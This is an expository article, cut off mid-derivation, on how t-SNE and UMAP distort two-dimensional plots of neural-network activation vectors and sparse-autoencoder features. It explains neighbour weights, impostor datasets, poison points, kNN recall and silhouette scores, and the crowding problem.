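# How t-SNE and UMAP distort pictures of neural representations

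## Two-dimensional pictures of activations and what readers take from them

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) are algorithms that draw high-dimensional data, meaning data with many numbers per item, as a two-dimensional scatterplot. Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008, and Leland McInnes and colleagues introduced UMAP in 2018. Each dot in the plot stands for one item: a cell in a biology paper, a person's genome in population genetics or, in research on neural networks, a list of numbers that the network computed while it processed a word. Both algorithms try to keep items that resemble each other close together on the page. They can do so only in part, because a flat page has too little room for all the relations that points can have in hundreds of dimensions. Some plots show groups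 that the data lack, others break up shapes that are whole in the data, and the distances between groups often mean little.

### Activation vectors and feature directions

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. The list of numbers that a layer produces for one input is an activation vector. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a separate activation vector for every token at every layer. The vector depends on the surrounding text as well as the token, so "Friday" has different vectors in a sentence about a deadline and a sentence about a party.

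A vector with 768 entries is a point in a space with one axis per entry. In this original space, the distance between two points is the ordinary one, the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. One layer can supply several clouds of such points. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, collected activation vectors from Alibaba's Qwen3 language models at three sites in each layer: the output of the attention step, which moves information between tokens; the output of the next step, which processes each token separately; and the residual stream, the running total to which both steps add their results.

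Single entries of an activation vector are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text, so many researchers look for meaning in directions instead. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in the original activation space, and a vector that extends further along that direction expresses the concept more strongly. The superposition hypothesis is that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, because a high-dimensional space has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions.

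A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that searches for these directions. It rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a fixed offset, each $d_i$ is a dictionary vector and each $f_i(x)$ is a non-negative number giving the amount of $d_i$ in $x$. Training reduces both the squared distance between $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and a penalty that grows with the amounts $f_i(x)$ and pushes most of them to zero. The vectors $d_i$, usually scaled to length one, are the feature directions. An early demonstration, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), used small models such as Pythia-70M. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the technique to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from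 Anthropic, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

These dictionaries describe the model imperfectly. The reconstructions in Templeton and colleagues' work left up to 35% of the variance in the activation vectors unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary did not fire in a sample of ten million tokens, so most of the dots in a scatterplot of that whole dictionary would represent these inactive features.

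A plot may show activation vectors or feature directions, and closeness means something different in each case. In a plot of activation vectors, each dot is one token in one context, and near neighbours are tokens for which the layer produced nearly the same vector. In a plot of feature directions, each dot is a dictionary entry, and near neighbours point in almost the same direction. Two features can fire on exactly the same tokens while their directions are at right angles, so firing together does not by itself bring features closer in a plot of directions.

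### One formula for every point, or all the points at once

A plot can raise questions that a researcher had not thought to ask. If she already has a question, such as whether the vectors for weekdays differ on average from those for months, she can compute the answer directly from the vectors. de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by 21 specialists in these methods, cite the statistician John Tukey, who called the eye "the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated". They report that plots led them to clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, and to wrong labels and duplicated samples in other datasets. A further check against the data could confirm each finding.

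The oldest common way to make such a plot is principal component analysis (PCA). PCA subtracts the average vector from every point and finds the direction along which the points then vary most. Next it finds the direction, at right angles to that one, along which they vary most among those that remain. Call these directions $w_1$ and $w_2$. The position of any point $x$ on the page is then

$$(\,w_1 \cdot (x - \bar{x}),\; w_2 \cdot (x - \bar{x})\,)$$

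where $\bar{x}$ is the average and the dot means: multiply matching entries and add up the products. Every point goes through this one formula. A new activation vector can go through it tomorrow and land in its place without moving any other dot.

A PCA plot projects the point cloud onto a plane, like a shadow, from the angle that spreads the points most. This can shorten distances but never lengthen them. If a wide blank strip separates two groups of dots in a PCA plot with equally scaled axes, a gap at least as wide separates the groups in the original space. But dots that are close together in the plot may represent points that are far apart in the original space, because the plot leaves out differences along other directions.

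How much a two-dimensional linear projection loses depends on the data. de Bodt and colleagues plotted 23,800 mouse brain cells, first reduced to 50 dimensions, and two principal components kept 49.1% of the variance. They also plotted about 486,000 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into vectors of 768 numbers. Two components kept only 6.6% of the variance in these vectors, and the plot was a fuzzy cloud. The paragraph vectors are much more like activation vectors than the cell data are, and results like this are a large part of why researchers turn to t-SNE and UMAP.

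t-SNE and UMAP first record which points are near neighbours in the original space. They then place a dot on the page for every point and repeatedly move all the dots together to lower a single score, which measures the mismatch between neighbour relations in the original space and on the page. Each dot's position therefore depends on all the others, and the algorithms have no formula that turns one vector into a position. This makes it awkward to add a new point, although variants such as parametric UMAP train a neural network to supply a formula. The horizontal and vertical axes have no meaning, and de Bodt and colleagues advise leaving them unlabelled.

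The plot can also depend on the starting positions and on chance. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that on some datasets the clusters and outliers change from one run to the next, while on others the plot comes out nearly the same every time even though the stable pattern is noise. Rerunning the algorithm can therefore reveal that a pattern is unreliable, but a pattern that appears in every run may still be absent from the data.

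### What a viewer reads off the dots

People automatically group things they see close together. Suppose a researcher collects a few thousand sentences containing the name of a weekday, a month or a colour, takes a model's activation vector at that word from one middle layer, and plots the vectors with UMAP. The example and its patterns are invented, but each pattern can lead readers to a familiar kind of conclusion.

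Two dots lie side by side in a plot, one for "Tuesday" in a sentence about a meeting and one for "Wednesday" in a sentence about a shop. The viewer concludes that the two tokens are alike, meaning that their activation vectors are close in the original space.

The weekday dots form a cluster, with white space between them and the dots for months. A reader concludes that the weekdays and months are separate groups, with few or no vectors between them. Readers can make bolder inferences just as easily. If the dots for "Friday" split into two clusters, a reader may suppose that the model distinguishes Friday as a deadline from Friday as the start of the weekend.

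The days of the week form a ring within their cluster, in order from Monday to Sunday and back to Monday. The viewer sees a continuous shape and infers that the activation vectors lie along a closed curve (a simple manifold) and that the layer represents the week as a cycle.

Finally, the weekday and month clusters lie close together, while the colours sit at the far edge of the page. The viewer takes this to mean that the weekday vectors are closer to the month vectors than to the colour vectors.

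t-SNE and UMAP do not support these readings equally well. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers in which analysts used plots of this sort, and sorted the analysts' purposes into seven tasks. From earlier benchmarks and user studies they judged t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding a point's neighbours, finding outliers and finding clusters. For comparing distances between points or between clusters, for judging how far labelled classes stand apart and for comparing the density of clusters, they recommended PCA or multidimensional scaling (MDS), a method that tries to reproduce all the pairwise distances. Continuous shapes do not appear among the seven tasks at all. de Bodt and colleagues, in their table of methods, list clusters as the typical thing to visualise with t-SNE and UMAP and assign continuous structures to other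 techniques.

In practice, researchers are less strict. Of the 136 papers, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP, often for tasks on the unsuitable list, and 44% gave no reason for their choice of method. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) also reports that analysts commonly interpret distances between clusters in plots that do not preserve them. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts are coarse. Almost none of the papers reported their settings, so the team judged each paper by its choice of method.

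Their advice to use PCA for distances also holds less well for vectors from language models. De Bodt and colleagues computed the correlation between distances in the original space and distances in the plot. For the mouse cells it was 0.92 with PCA, 0.45 with t-SNE and 0.53 with UMAP. For the Wikipedia paragraphs PCA reached only 0.32, slightly better than t-SNE at 0.27 and UMAP at 0.23, while MDS did best at 0.63. A two-dimensional PCA plot of such vectors is made by a simpler rule than a UMAP plot, but its distances are still inaccurate.

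### Two elementary errors

A plot can put two dots close together although their vectors are far apart in the original space (false neighbours), or far apart although their vectors are close (separated neighbours). In the invented plot, a "Tuesday" dot among the colours would have false neighbours there and be separated from its true neighbours among the weekdays.

Mistakes about groups and shapes are made up of separated neighbours and false neighbours. If the algorithm cuts a single cloud into two islands, neighbouring points on opposite sides of the cut become separated neighbours. If it opens a ring into an arc, the same happens at the break. If it lays two distinct groups on top of each other, points from different groups become false neighbours. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses similar terms for whole plots, calling a plot a false positive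 if it shows clusters that the data don't have and a false negative if it shows no clusters when the data are clustered.

A picture can show every point's nearest neighbours correctly and still mislead readers about which groups are close to each other. If every dot's nearest neighbours belong to its own island, the islands of months and colours could trade places on the page without changing any neighbour relations. For this reason *Ptolemy* (2026), which describes a system that uses UMAP to lay out the steps of data analyses like a map, allows readers to conclude from a long distance only that two items are unrelated, never that they are twice as unrelated as another pair. Even the weaker conclusion assumes that UMAP has not placed two true neighbours far apart.

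Some errors are unavoidable in a two-dimensional picture. In a space with ten axes, for example, one point can sit at the centre with twenty others at distance 1 from it, one in each direction along each axis. Any two of the twenty are at least 1.41 apart, so all twenty have the centre as their nearest neighbour. In a plane, a point can be the strictly nearest neighbour of at most five others, because any two of them must be more than 60 degrees apart as seen from it. Whatever the algorithm, at least fifteen of the twenty therefore no longer have the centre as their single nearest neighbour. Bergam and colleagues cite a more general 2026 proof by Snoeck and others that every method that draws data in a fixed number of dimensions misrepresents the neighbourhoods of almost all datasets.

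### Putting numbers on a plot

kNN recall counts neighbour errors. Choose a number $k$, list each point's $k$ nearest neighbours in the original space, list its $k$ nearest neighbours in the plot, and take the share of the first list that reappears in the second. The average over all points is the kNN recall of the plot. Suppose that $k$ is 5 and that the five vectors nearest to one "Tuesday" are three other Tuesdays, a Monday and a Wednesday. If the plot keeps the three Tuesdays among the dot's five nearest but replaces the Monday and the Wednesday with two Aprils, the recall for that point is 3/5, or 0.6. The lists are equally long, so each separated neighbour leaves a slot that a false neighbour fills, and one number covers both errors.

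De Bodt and colleagues measured recall on the Wikipedia paragraphs with $k$ set to 10 and the algorithms at or near their default settings. Recall was 0.26 for t-SNE, 0.08 for UMAP and 0.00, after rounding, for PCA. Random placement would give about 0.00002, so t-SNE and UMAP both do far better than chance, but the t-SNE plot still misses about three in four of the closest neighbours and the UMAP plot more than nine in ten. *Ptolemy* calls local proximity in a UMAP plot a reliable sign of similarity. At this scale, proximity is at most a reliable sign of broad resemblance, such as a shared topic, and doesn't show that the nearest dots are the nearest vectors.

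Recall counts a neighbour that slips from tenth place to eleventh as lost, just like one that lands across the page, so low recall does not mean that the rest of the neighbourhood is random. De Bodt and colleagues found islands in the UMAP plot that matched topics such as video games and mathematics. However, a language model produced the topic labels by summarising clusters found in the plot itself, so the labels show that the islands have coherent contents, but not that gaps separate the topics in the original space.

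The silhouette score deals with groups. For one point, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own group and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The point's score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the score of a grouping is the average over all points. It runs from -1 to 1. Values near 1 mean compact groups far apart, values near 0 mean hardly any separation, and negative values mean that points lie closer to another group than to their own. If a weekday dot lies on average 2 units from the other weekday dots and 8 units from the months, its score is (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. If the corresponding distances in the original space are 9 and 10, the score there is 0.1. A silhouette score is therefore uninformative without a statement of the space in which someone computed it. The origin of the groups matters too. A researcher who draws outlines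 around the islands in a plot and then scores those groups in the same plot will get a high value almost by construction, whereas groups fixed beforehand, such as the seven day names, can fail the test.

The silhouette score of the data can change while a plot's kNN recall stays the same. Adding 100 to every distance in the example with a silhouette score of 0.75 raises $a$ to 102 and $b$ to 108, and the score falls to 0.06. Every point keeps the same neighbours in the same order, so a plot that had a kNN recall of 1 still has it.

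## From distances to neighbour weights

Adding a constant to the distances, as in the silhouette example, can also leave a t-SNE or UMAP plot almost unchanged, because both methods first replace the distances in the original space with neighbour weights. These weights set how strongly the layout will hold two points together, and the layout step receives no other information about the original space, except in programs that take the starting positions from PCA. If two datasets differ only in ways that leave the weights unchanged, their plots cannot show the difference.

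### Perplexity and the weights of t-SNE

t-SNE centres a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve on each point and weights the other points by the height of the curve at their distance. van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, define the weight from point $i$ to point $j$ as

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

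Here $\|x_i - x_j\|^2$ is the squared distance between the two points, and the scale $\sigma_i$ is the width of the curve around point $i$. The denominator is the sum of the curve's heights at all the other points, so the weights from any one point sum to 1.

Suppose a point has three others at squared distances 1, 2 and 5, and $2\sigma^2 = 1$. The three exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.007, and dividing each by their sum, 0.510, gives weights of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The farthest point is 2.24 times as far away as the nearest and gets about one fifty-fifth of its weight. A wider curve spreads the weight more evenly. With $2\sigma^2 = 2$, the weights are 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08.

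The user does not choose these scales. She chooses one number for the whole dataset, the perplexity, and t-SNE looks for the scale at each point that produces it. The perplexity of a point's weights is

$$\mathrm{Perp} = 2^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how widely the weight is spread. A point that divides its weight equally among 30 others has a perplexity of exactly 30, so the number works as a smooth count of neighbours. In the example it is 1.9 with the narrower curve and 2.4 with the wider one. Perplexity rises steadily with the scale, so a binary search, which repeatedly halves the interval that must contain the answer, finds the right scale quickly. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as the typical range.

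Since the search runs separately for each point, a point in a crowded region gets a narrow curve and an isolated point gets a wide one. At a perplexity of 30 both have about 30 effective neighbours, however far away those neighbours are.

The weights in the two directions can differ. An isolated point's nearest neighbour may sit in a dense cluster and have dozens of closer points of its own. t-SNE therefore averages the two directions and divides by the number of points $n$:

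$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

The layout is fitted to the table $P$ of these symmetrised weights, which sum to 1. Van der Maaten and Hinton also considered a simpler rule with a single scale for all pairs. Under that rule, an isolated point would have almost no weight to any other point, so its position on the page would hardly affect the score. The averaged rule gives every point some influence because each point's weights total at least $1/2n$. This minimum also means that isolated points have neighbours they must stay near, and Bergam and colleagues use it to bound how far out t-SNE can draw an outlier.

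### n_neighbors and the weights of UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, arrive at their weights through category theory, but the calculation itself is short. The user chooses a number $k$, which the software calls n_neighbors. UMAP finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each point and records them in a neighbour graph. Pairs in which neither point is on the other's list have weight 0. For a neighbour $j$ of point $i$ the weight is

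$$w_{i \to j} = \exp\left(\frac{-\max(0,\, d(x_i, x_j) - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

The distance $d$ is not squared, and $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour, ignoring exact duplicates. The nearest neighbour therefore always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. UMAP searches for the local scale $\sigma_i$ at which the $k$ weights add up to $\log_2 k$. With $k = 15$ the total is 3.9, so the other fourteen neighbours share 2.9.

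Subtracting $\rho_i$ assumes that every point is connected to at least one other, and giving every point's weights the same total assumes that the points are spread evenly over their manifold, which is rarely true of real data. Topos Institute's *Understanding UMAP* (2024) describes the procedure as stretching the space by a different amount around each point until the data look evenly spread. McInnes and colleagues chose $\log_2 k$ as the total because it worked in their experiments.

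The three neighbours from the t-SNE example lie at plain distances of 1, 1.41 and 2.24. Subtracting the smallest leaves 0, 0.41 and 1.24. With $k = 3$, the weights must add up to 1.58, which requires a scale of 0.56 and gives weights of 1, 0.48 and 0.11.

UMAP combines the two directions by the rule

$$w_{ij} = w_{i \to j} + w_{j \to i} - w_{i \to j}\, w_{j \to i}$$

Topos Institute explains the formula by treating each weight as the probability that a link exists, so the combined weight is the probability that at least one of two independent links exists. Weights of 0.48 and 0.20 combine to 0.58. If either weight is 1, the combined weight is 1, so even the most remote point has one link of full strength. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021) found in *On UMAP's true loss function* that each point's weights still typically sum to about $\log_2 k$ after this step. They also found that the layout step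 makes little use of the weights beyond which points are linked.

### A constant that cancels

Now add 100 to each squared distance in the example, so that they become 101, 102 and 105. For t-SNE, every exponential shrinks by the same factor:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{d^2 + C}{2\sigma^2}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{C}{2\sigma^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The factor containing $C$ appears in the numerator of the weight and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. With $2\sigma^2 = 1$ the weights are again 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Their perplexity is also unchanged, so the search returns the same scale. The farthest point is now 1.02 times as far away as the nearest, down from 2.24 times, yet it still gets one fifty-fifth of the nearest point's weight.

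Multiplying all distances by a common factor does not change the weights either, because the scales change by the same factor. Dividing the new squared distances by 100 gives 1.01, 1.02 and 1.05, and the search then finds $2\sigma^2 = 0.01$. The weights stay the same even though the three points are now almost equally far away.

UMAP subtracts the nearest neighbour's distance from each plain distance, so a constant added to every plain distance cancels exactly. If the three neighbours move from 1, 1.41 and 2.24 to 11, 11.41 and 12.24, the subtraction still leaves 0, 0.41 and 1.24. The neighbour lists, the local scale and the weights all stay the same.

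Adding the constant to the squared distances, as in the t-SNE example, changes UMAP's weights a little. The plain distances become 10.05, 10.10 and 10.25, and the weights go from 1, 0.48 and 0.11 to 1, 0.51 and 0.07. A larger constant barely changes them further. For a large $C$, the distance $\sqrt{d^2 + C}$ is approximately $\sqrt{C} + d^2 / (2\sqrt{C})$. Subtracting the nearest distance removes the first term, and dividing by the local scale cancels the factor $1/(2\sqrt{C})$. In near-equidistant data, UMAP's weights therefore behave much like those of t-SNE.

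### Impostor data

Points with these shifted distances exist, which needs checking because not every table of numbers is a possible table of distances. One way to construct them is to give each point its own extra coordinate, equal to $\sqrt{C/2}$ for that point and 0 for all the others. Any two points then differ by $\sqrt{C/2}$ in each of their two new coordinates, which adds $C/2 + C/2 = C$ to their squared distance.

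Bergam and colleagues use a construction that needs fewer dimensions, at most $n-1$ for $n$ points. They shrink all the squared distances by the same factor so that the largest is a small number, add 1 to each, and recover coordinates for the points with classical multidimensional scaling. They call the result an impostor dataset. Its points are all almost equally far apart, yet t-SNE computes the same table $P$ from it as from the original.

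Their Theorem 3 generalizes this. For any dataset divided into groups and any fraction $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is another dataset of the same size whose silhouette score for the same groups is $\epsilon$ times the original, and t-SNE has exactly the same possible outputs for both at every perplexity. The possible outputs are all the arrangements of dots at which no small move improves t-SNE's objective, including the best arrangement. The proof gradually makes the distances between the original points more equal. This leaves $P$ unchanged while the silhouette score falls continuously towards zero, passing through every value in between. Apart from rounding errors, runs on the two datasets from the same starting positions would give the same plot.

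Corollary 4 gives an extreme case. If a dataset consists of two equal-sized groups, with all points in a group identical, its best t-SNE plot shows two such groups and has a silhouette score of 1. The same plot is also the best one for other datasets with silhouette scores anywhere between 0 and 1. Bergam and colleagues prove matching results for two other common measures of clustering, the Calinski-Harabasz index and the Dunn index, so the finding isn't specific to the silhouette score.

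They also built an impostor from real data, using PBMC3k, a standard dataset of blood cells that has 2,638 cells with 50 numbers each after preprocessing. The t-SNE plots of the cells and of their impostor are hard to tell apart, but the impostor has a much lower silhouette score, and its clusters are much fainter in a display of all the pairwise distances. UMAP gave a similar result on the same data, except that the clusters changed places on the page, as expected if the weights shift slightly. The theorems cover only t-SNE, and Verma, one of the three researchers, notes in the slides *Perils of Using t-SNE (and friends)* that no theoretical results exist for UMAP.

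The impostor cells still have structure. Every point keeps its neighbours in the original order, so an algorithm that groups points by their nearest neighbours would find the same groups in both datasets. The plot exaggerates the strength of the clusters, meaning the width of the gaps compared with the width of the groups. Suppose that the weekday vectors from the invented example form a tight island. The weights behind it could come from weekday vectors that lie 5 units from each other and 20 from the months, or from vectors whose distances are close to 100 within the group and only slightly larger between groups. A reader can therefore conclude from the island that weekdays mostly have weekdays for neighbours, but not that a wide gap separates them from the months.

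### Near-equidistant data

A regular simplex is a set of points that are all equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. A regular simplex of $n$ points fits in $n-1$ dimensions. The squared distances in any dataset can be shifted and rescaled until they are all within 1% of 1, or within any smaller tolerance, without changing t-SNE's weights. So t-SNE can produce every plot it can produce from any data using only data very close to a regular simplex (Lemma 6 of Bergam and colleagues). Theorem 5 restates this as instability. Any two t-SNE plots with the same number of dots, however different they look, can come from two datasets whose squared distances agree pair by pair to within 1%.

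The search for a scale causes this. When all distances are equal, every other point gets the weight $1/(n-1)$ and the perplexity is $n-1$ at any scale. If the distances differ even slightly, the search can make the curve narrow enough to turn those differences into large differences in weight. For the point with squared distances 1.01, 1.02 and 1.05, matching the requested perplexity turns a 4% difference in squared distance between the nearest and the farthest into a 55-fold difference in weight.

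Bergam and colleagues took a regular simplex of 200 points and altered its distances in several ways, each by 1% or less. The resulting t-SNE plots differed strikingly from each other, and UMAP was similarly unstable on the same datasets.

The researchers chose these disturbances to produce particular plots, so the test shows what tiny differences can do, not what a random disturbance of the same size would usually do. When data are nearly equidistant, the whole plot depends on differences of about one percent, and a reader needs some independent reason to believe that differences this small carry information. High-dimensional data are often nearly equidistant. Feature directions may well be, since unit vectors at right angles to one another are all equally far apart.

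### Why ignoring the constant can help

Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that the cancellation can also be useful. If each data point consists of a few meaningful coordinates and many coordinates of independent noise, the noise adds a sum of many small random squares to the squared distance between any two points. With enough noise coordinates, the random variations largely average out, and the sum is nearly the same for every pair. The noise then acts much like an added constant, which t-SNE removes.

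For Gaussian noise in $M$ dimensions, the standard deviation of a squared distance divided by its mean is $\sqrt{2/M}$. This ratio is 100% in two dimensions, 14% in 100 dimensions and 3% in 2,000. Distances in a high-dimensional cloud therefore bunch around one value, whereas distances on a page vary widely. A method that tries to copy the high-dimensional distances would need an equally narrow range of distances on the page, which is impossible. t-SNE avoids this problem because its weights depend only on the differences between squared distances. This argument comes from Lee and Verleysen (2011), *Shift-invariant similarities circumvent distance concentration in stochastic neighbor embedding and variants*.

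They believe this explains much of the success of t-SNE and related methods over older ones that copy distances. They point to NeRV, which computes its weights as t-SNE does but uses a different formula for distances on the page. It performed as well as t-SNE, so the shared weights are a plausible explanation. The abstract of *Two key properties of dimensionality reduction methods* (Lee and Verleysen, 2014) reports that classical methods improved significantly when they were given the properties they lacked, including low sensitivity to this bunching of distances.

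An experiment by Bergam and colleagues also supports the defence. They drew points from two Gaussian clusters in 250 dimensions, then in 500, and so on up to 4,000. The pairwise distances became more and more equal, but the t-SNE plot kept showing the two clusters. The plot correctly reflected how the data arose, while a silhouette score computed in the original space would give weaker and weaker evidence of the clusters as the dimension grew.

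However, noise adds only approximately the same amount to every squared distance. If noise in 2,000 dimensions adds 100 on average, the 3% variation means that it adds about 94 for some pairs and 106 for others. In the example with squared distances 1, 2 and 5, this would often scramble the order of the three neighbours. Structure that changes the squared distances by much more than 3 still shows up in the weights, but finer structure is mostly lost. You can't tell from the weights whether a point's neighbours reflect structure or noise, because t-SNE gives each point 30 effective neighbours either way.

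### What PCA does to the constant

Researchers often reduce their data to a few dozen dimensions with PCA before they run t-SNE, which breaks the exact cancellation. Adding a constant to all the squared distances adds variance equally in every direction, and 1,000 points have 999 directions. If PCA keeps 50 of them, it discards about 95% of the constant before t-SNE begins, so the reduced data are much more clustered than the original data.

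Even after PCA, the plot is an unreliable guide to the strength of clusters. Bergam and colleagues applied the impostor construction at various strengths to 1,000 points from two Gaussians in 100 dimensions. After PCA, the plots were no longer identical, but datasets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar plots. A silhouette score computed after PCA can also considerably overstate the separation between groups of activation vectors in the original space.

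### One very close neighbour

The constant cancels only if it applies to all of a point's neighbours. Lee and Verleysen point out that near-duplicates violate this condition, as in document collections with several scans or copies of the same page. A set of activation vectors can also contain near-duplicates, for instance from boilerplate text that recurs across web pages.

If a near-duplicate at squared distance 0.1 joins the neighbours at 101, 102 and 105, keeping the perplexity at 1.9 requires a curve about 38 times wider, measured by $2\sigma^2$, because the original curve would give all the weight to the near-duplicate. With the wider curve, the near-duplicate gets 0.83. The other three, which previously got 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, now get almost equal weights of 0.06, 0.06 and 0.05.

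Lee and Verleysen's remedy is to raise all distances below some threshold, such as the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, to that threshold. McInnes and colleagues note that UMAP's subtraction of the nearest distance has a similar practical effect. But here the nearest distance is the one to the near-duplicate, which is close to zero, so subtracting it barely changes the others. With $k = 4$, UMAP would give the near-duplicate a weight of 1 and each of the other three neighbours about a third.

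Bergam and colleagues exploit the same weakness with what they call a poison point. They drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. When they added a single point at the mean of the data, the two clusters disappeared from the plot. The same happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points. A PCA plot of the same data still showed two clusters, because a point at the mean adds no variance in any direction.

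The central point is the nearest neighbour of almost every other point, as the centre was for the twenty points in ten dimensions, because the data lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the mean. For 400 points exactly equidistant from one another, a perplexity of 30 would put 55% of each point's weight on the centre and divide the rest equally among the other 399. In the two-cluster data, slightly more of the remaining weight goes to a point's own cluster, but the widened curve reduces this difference, as it did for the three neighbours of the near-duplicate.

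A lower perplexity puts more of the weight on the centre, and a perplexity of 1 puts all of it there. For that case, Bergam and colleagues prove that adding one point can make clustered and unclustered data indistinguishable (Theorem 7). In one dataset, all points are equidistant, so the silhouette score is 0 for any grouping. In the other, the squared distances are 1 within each of two groups and 3 between them, which gives a silhouette score of 0.42. With a point added at the mean, both datasets produce the same table $P$. A perplexity of 1 is far below normal use, so the evidence for ordinary settings comes from the experiments.

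The same thing happened with text data, though it took more than one poison point. The researchers took 2,225 BBC News articles on five topics (business, entertainment, politics, sport and technology), each represented by a vector of 1,024 numbers from the language model RoBERTa. They ran k-means, a clustering algorithm that represents each cluster by its average, to find two clusters. They made each poison point by averaging one of the two cluster centres with ten randomly chosen articles, which put the point between the true topics. Adding 220 such points, about 10% of the data, halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot, measured on the original articles and their true topics. In comparison, adding 1,100 points far from the data, about half the number of articles, left the five topics as distinct as before.

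In a test with 1,000 points from two Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions, adding a single poison point did not damage UMAP's picture as much as t-SNE's, but adding several could significantly change the shapes of the clusters. One possible reason is that UMAP limits the weight of each neighbour. With $k = 15$, a point's weights to its neighbours total 3.9, and the central poison point can take at most 1 of that. The other fourteen neighbours stay linked with similar weights, so if most of them belong to the point's own cluster, the neighbour graph still shows which cluster the point belongs to.

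Bergam and colleagues designed the added points to do harm, so their tests don't show how often ordinary data contain similar points. Such points may be easier to find than the word "poison" suggests, because any vector close to the average of a high-dimensional dataset is a candidate. A researcher can look for them by counting how often each vector appears among the nearest neighbours of the others in the original space. A vector that appears in most of these neighbour lists plays the same role as an added point.

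## Attraction and repulsion in the layout

The neighbour weights determine which points should stay together, but not where on the page they go. The layout step moves the points slightly in each of several hundred rounds, and their positions after the last round are the plot.

### The crowding problem

Stochastic neighbor embedding (SNE), the predecessor of t-SNE, measured closeness on the page with a bell-shaped curve, as it did in the original space. It tended to pile dots up in the middle of the plot, which van der Maaten and Hinton attribute to what they call the crowding problem. Suppose 1,024 points are spread evenly through a ten-dimensional ball around one point. Halving the radius divides the volume by 1,024, so on average only one of these points lies within half the ball's radius. On the page, halving the radius divides the area by only four, so the outer ring has just three times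 the room of the inner disc. A plot that draws the one near point at the right distance must therefore put most of the others much too far away. In SNE, each of these too-distant dots exerts a tiny pull, and their combined effect is to crush the dots together and prevent gaps from opening between clusters.

The remedy in t-SNE is a different measure of closeness on the page. If $y_i$ is the position of dot $i$, the closeness of two dots is

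$$c_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2}$$

This is the curve of Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives t-SNE its "t". It has a heavy tail, so it falls towards zero much more slowly than a bell curve. For a closeness of one half, two dots must be 0.83 apart under the bell curve $\exp(-d^2)$ and 1 apart under the heavy-tailed curve. For a closeness of one hundredth, the distances are 2.1 and 9.9. Moderately distant points can therefore move far out on the page without being pulled back to the centre, which relieves the crowding but stretches moderate distances far more than short ones.

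Kobak, Linderman and colleagues (2019) made the heaviness of the t-SNE kernel's tail adjustable in *Heavy-tailed kernels reveal a finer cluster structure in t-SNE visualisations*. With tails heavier than the standard one, plots of handwritten digits, single cells and library books split into finer clusters that standard t-SNE does not show.

### The t-SNE loss as two forces

To compare the page with the neighbour weights $p_{ij}$, t-SNE divides each closeness by the sum $Z$ of all of them, so that the values $q_{ij} = c_{ij}/Z$ also sum to 1. The layout step then lowers the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of proportions approximates another:

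$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} = \text{constant} - \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log c_{ij} + \log Z$$

Drawing two close neighbours far apart makes $c_{ij}$ small where $p_{ij}$ is large, which raises the loss a lot. Drawing two unrelated points side by side raises it only slightly, by adding a little to $Z$. A crowded plot therefore has a lower loss with false neighbours than with true neighbours separated.

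The loss falls fastest if each dot moves in the direction

$$4\sum_j p_{ij}\, c_{ij}\,(y_j - y_i) \;+\; 4\sum_j q_{ij}\, c_{ij}\,(y_i - y_j)$$

The first sum is the attraction, which pulls dot $i$ towards every dot with which it shares a neighbour weight and is nearly zero for all other pairs. The second sum is the repulsion, which pushes dot $i$ away from every other dot. It contains no neighbour weights, so the data influence it only through the positions the dots have already taken.

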